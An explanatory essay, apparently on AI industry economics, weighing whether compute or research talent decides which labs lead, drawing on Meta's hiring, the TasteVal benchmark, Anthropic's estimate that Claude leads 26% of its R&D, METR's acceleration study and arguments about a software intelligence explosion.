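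### Meta and the price of researchers

A rich firm can also try to hire the researchers who find methods that scale. If it succeeds, both readings of the bitter lesson imply that the firm with the most to spend will lead.

In 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The Scale deal alone cost nearly as much as OpenAI spent on compute that year, although it also gave Meta a share of a business.

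Money can persuade leading researchers to move, but it has not yet bought Meta the lead. By Epoch AI's median estimate, Meta's new group was using about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 84% as many as Anthropic. Based on compute alone, Meta would be less than a month behind Anthropic. Yet in December 2026 Pejic left Meta out of the frontier race, remarking that its Llama models lack clout in the market.

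Sales are a weak measure of a model's quality, so Meta's models may be better than its market position suggests. A year and a half may also be too short a time to judge its new lab, because the recruits had to build or adapt training software, try out ideas together and then complete a large run.

Researchers still seem harder to buy than chips. One H100 is as good as another, but a researcher may have done well because of colleagues, tools and unpublished results that stayed behind at the old firm. A buyer also has to pick the right people, which takes some of the judgement it hopes to acquire. Researchers can also refuse an offer. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Amodei asks new hires to explain to the rival firms they rejected why they did so, so at least some candidates choose for reasons other than pay. A firm could still buy a good team. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay very well,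 and they would probably lose many of their researchers if they stopped.

### Enough compute and the most compute

A great deal of compute may be necessary for leading but not sufficient. Meta had a million H100 equivalents and was not one of the three leading labs, which is evidence that compute is not sufficient. SpaceX is further evidence, to the extent that it could have used the chips it rented out. Neither case is evidence that a firm can lead without a great deal of compute, because all three leading labs had about as much as Meta or more.

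Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats both researchers and compute as necessary, using a formula in which progress is proportional to:

L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is research labour and K is research compute. If either is zero, so is progress, but a firm with plenty of both can make up for having less of one by having more of the other. A firm with twice its rival's research compute and the same amount of labour progresses 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. The rival can cancel that advantage with 1.76 times as much research labour, or with researchers who are 1.76 times as productive. These figures are only illustrative because the exponents are assumptions.

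Mertens and colleagues write that lasting dominance requires *superior* access to compute, meaning more than rivals have. The comparison of firms supports a weaker requirement, that a firm needs enough compute to stay within reach of the biggest users. Epoch AI judged Anthropic "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI in compute at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's models caught up with OpenAI's during 2026. It is uncertain how far behind in compute a firm can be and still compete, though a factor of 1.5 was evidently not too much.

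OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research and development compute in 2024 as Z.ai did in the year to June 2025. By the lag formula, that ratio would put Z.ai about 14 months behind, but its lag on cybersecurity tasks is 6–7 months. Learning from stronger models may explain part of the difference, and one set of tasks is a narrow basis for comparison. Z.ai is still behind, as one would expect if a firm can make a lot of progress with little compute but can't reach the frontier.

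A firm that took the lead with little compute would refute the claim that a firm needs a lot of compute to lead. Such a firm would be hard to identify while it still had little compute, because a leading model would soon attract the money to buy more. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at about 90 times that rate. Anyone who looked only at the later figure would think Anthropic had always had a lot of compute.

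## What changes when AI systems do the research

Meta has found it harder to buy a leading research team than to buy chips. But if AI models can do the research, a firm can get more researchers by running more chips, and the biggest buyer of compute may also end up with the best methods.

The bitter lesson may also apply to AI research itself. Sutton advised researchers to stop building their knowledge of chess or grammar into AI systems and to let the systems discover it through search and learning. A researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying is human knowledge too, so a general method with enough compute might eventually beat it. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI systems develop their own successors and only compute limits the pace of progress.

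For this to put the firm with the most compute in the lead, four premises have to hold:

1. AI models can do researchers' work, including deciding which experiments to run.
2. A firm gets more of that work by using more chips.
3. More research work leads to better methods, and a shortage of something else doesn't hold it back.
4. Rivals can't get equally good research out of fewer chips.

### Models against experts

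Models are already good at carrying out experiments that someone else has designed. In one benchmark, CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and could solve nearly every task fifteen months later.

Choosing the experiments takes more judgement. *TasteVal*, a benchmark that Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn released in October 2026, tests this separately from coding. Its eight tasks include selecting pre-training data and training small language models. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent (Claude Opus 4.8) runs it, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip and must finish within 120 hours.

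Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same job with the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts attempted each task. A model's compute multiplier is the compute used in the best expert attempt divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 hours of compute and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 on the eight tasks, excluding one it refused. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly from task to task. The model's attempts cost $282 each on average, about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt.

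The best models' multiplier, which measures how quickly they match a good researcher, has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, however much of the 40 hours they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, so their ability to surpass a good researcher is improving much more slowly.

### What the tasks leave out

In these tasks, someone has already chosen the problem and provided a quick, reliable way to score the answer. Frontier researchers often have to work out for themselves how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance because there were so few tasks, and the experts Opus 5.0 was compared with could see their scores.

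The ability to decide which problems deserve attention is hard even to test. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, where the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. Anthropic focused on cases where people agree, but still estimates that human researchers match the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can recognise a method that scales, the skill that matters most on the rival reading of the bitter lesson. Its 40 hours on one H100 come to about 6 × 10^19 FLOP at 40% utilization, roughly a five-millionth of a frontier training run. A model judged on its score at that point should pick whatever works best in a short run, which in the reinforcement learning experiments described earlier would have been the wrong recipe for a long one.

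None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, possibly because short tasks reward combining existing ideas. Most of the better model submissions combined known techniques. One clear weakness of the models, compared with the experts, was in checking whether an improvement was due to chance. The best experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

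The models do less well on ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. The first premise therefore holds for a growing part of research, but there is little evidence yet that it holds for choosing problems or inventing new methods.

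### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. No category reached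 full autonomy, but Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work.

Anthropic's own models therefore did both the investigating and the rating. They might make the same mistakes about what counts as leading, and using a second Claude model wouldn't necessarily correct them. The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, since a task counts only once it passes the threshold from collaboration to leadership, and many tasks could have been just below it in February.

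A share of the work is also different from a share of the progress. If Claude's 26% of the work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The gain could be larger because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller if the tasks that people still lead delay everything else.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside check on the effect, based on 11 weeks that METR staff spent at the company interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain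 it.

The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

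With training compute ruled out, experiment compute is still another possible cause. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them proportionally more compute for testing ideas. He finds that counting this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. His earlier formula, labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, gives a similar answer. If labour and compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain on a log scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. One could object that the extra compute should count towards AI's share because AI made it worth buying. Either way, Anthropic needed the chips to get the full benefit of its AI researchers.

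### From chips to researchers

A firm with more chips can run more AI researchers. *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August.

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, argues that a compute advantage becomes more valuable as AI takes over more of the research. When people do all the research, a firm can use extra chips only to run more experiments, but once AI does some of it, the firm can also use them to run more AI researchers. The table uses Tadepalli's formula to show the size of this effect, assuming that two firms have equally good models and human staff and divide their compute in the same way. In the middle column, people and AI each contribute half of the exponent on labour.

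| Larger firm's compute relative to smaller firm's | Its research speed if people do all the research | If people and AI contribute equally | If AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 10 times | 2.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

The last column overstates the benefit to the larger firm. A thousand agents working at once can't build on each other's results as well as one agent working a thousand times as long can build on its own, and many of them will have the same idea. Parrack's earlier figure of 1.9 times for a 3.5-fold advantage allows for this.

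Parrack considers three objections, one of which is that China might pool its compute while American firms keep theirs separate. At his nine-to-one ratio of US to Chinese compute, a US lab with a fifth of American compute would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that used all of China's. Separate firms also repeat each other's secret research. Parrack writes that if China put half its compute into research, each US frontier lab could match it, and the US would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for other purposes. That figure assumes that only one US lab matches China, since (9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 17. If five labs did, it would be 13.

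Another objection is that export controls might fail while the US is deliberately slowing its research. A firm's advantage in AI researchers also lasts only as long as its rivals can't get comparable numbers of chips. The remaining objection is that the US might accidentally lose its lead and China might pull ahead. This is the hardest one to answer with an argument based on compute alone, because a country or firm with better models gets more research out of each chip and so might stay ahead of a rival with more chips.

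### Experiments still cost compute

The third premise, that more research work leads to better methods, depends on how well researchers can substitute for experiment compute, which existing estimates don't settle. Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that could hold back AI research even if models became excellent researchers, including compute for experiments, compute for running the models, data, and human labour for whatever AI still can't do.

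When AI labour is cheap, experiments make up a larger share of the cost of research. TasteVal prices its chip at $2.50 an hour, so 40 hours cost $100. That is about 1% of the average cost of an expert's attempt, but about a third of the cost of an attempt by Opus 5.5. The share is presumably higher still at a frontier lab, where one experiment can occupy thousands of chips.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall AI progress. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company had observed, which the essay considers far too pessimistic. Both figures are guesses about one point in time, but they imply that making researchers faster speeds up overall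 progress by much less.

TasteVal roughly estimates how much experiment compute a model saves by thinking more. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle, it became 1.38 times as efficient for 53% more money, though the margin of error includes no gain. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. The best models closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030. Until then, firms will have to run most of the experiments whose results they care about.

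### Whether progress could accelerate itself

If AI systems improve AI methods, and the improved systems then do better research, progress might keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. This is called a software intelligence explosion. The first firm to reach this point might gain a great deal without buying more compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether scale-dependent innovations make this less likely. Many models of the process depend on a quantity r:

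r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Progress accelerates if r is above a threshold, usually 1, because research improves faster than further improvements get harder to find. Below that threshold, progress slows down.

Researchers have estimated r from years when training compute was growing rapidly. Davidson's example is mixture-of-experts models. Suppose they are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A company that adopts the design early and then scales up will count the fourfold gain as progress in methods, although much of it came from the additional compute. On a fixed stock of chips, it would have to make do with the smaller gain. (Davidson made up all his numbers for illustration.)

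He thinks the error is probably small, because he guesses that companies compare successive models, which differ only a little in compute. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. A fairer test would train a model with 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 amount. If matching that smaller model with 2025 methods takes 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain on a fixed stock of chips is 2.5-fold.

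On a log scale, the ratio of the growth rates is ln 2.5 / ln 3.3, or about 0.77, so the correction lowers r by about a quarter. That matters little if r is 2 or 0.5, because it stays on the same side of the threshold of 1. But if the uncorrected estimate was 1.2, the corrected one is about 0.9, and the predicted acceleration becomes a slowdown. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on r not being close to 1, and on his guess about how companies measure progress. He asks the companies to publish the figures that would settle the question.

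Even if AI does all the research, scale-dependent innovations will still favour firms that keep buying chips.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, but think this figure has been rising.

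That estimate leaves out improvements in experimental judgement, which Jaffe and Sherburn include. On their tasks, the compute multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on the index, so each point makes experiment compute about 15% more effective (ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151). If frontier research improved at the same rate and AI directed all of it, progress would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. But if a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's research, which is far from full automation.

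### Public models and unreleased ones

The fourth premise fails if a rival with fewer chips has better AI researchers. But to some extent, all firms can use the same ones. Opus 5.5 is publicly available, so a firm that can't recruit leading experts can pay to use it for help with experiments. This narrows the differences in research talent between firms, so compute accounts for more of the gap that remains.

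The developer of the best model has an additional advantage because it can use a new model for research before anyone else. Suppose AI does all the research and one firm has twice its rival's compute. By Tadepalli's formula, the larger firm progresses twice as fast if their models are equally good. The smaller firm can match that pace if it has an unreleased model that does 3.5 times as much research per chip (2^(1/0.55) = 3.5). A model that does twice as much research per chip and gets twice as much out of each experiment would also be enough.

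Such a difference is possible but far from certain. If the doubling time on TasteVal applied to frontier research, a model three months ahead of the public ones would make experiment compute twice as effective. The quality of the final results improves much more slowly, and by that measure the same lead would bring a gain of only about 15%. The tasks also measure time saved on a single chip. A firm with twice the chips can run twice as many experiments at once, but it may still have to wait as long for each result before choosing the next experiment. Extra chips therefore only partly substitute for a model that needs fewer rounds of experiments.

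The better model comes from earlier research and the compute that went into it. Two firms with the same number of chips today can therefore progress at different speeds because one found better methods last year. A newcomer that matched the leader's chips and rented its public model would still have weaker AI researchers on each chip. Good research would lead to both a better product and faster research afterwards.

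A small lead need not grow into an enormous one. Suppose two firms have equal, constant compute, learn nothing from each other, and start six months apart. The follower then goes through the same stages as the leader, always six months later, but how far apart their methods are in efficiency depends on the pace of progress. If efficiency triples each year, the leader's methods are 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. If it improves ninefold each year, they are three times as efficient.

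By METR's central estimate, a six-month lead at Anthropic's present pace represents nearly as much progress as a year's lead did before October 2025. By the lower estimate that includes other developers' models, it represents as much as an eight-month lead did then. A follower could shorten the lag by buying more compute, having better ideas or copying the leader's methods. Anthropic seems to take the risk of copying seriously, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".
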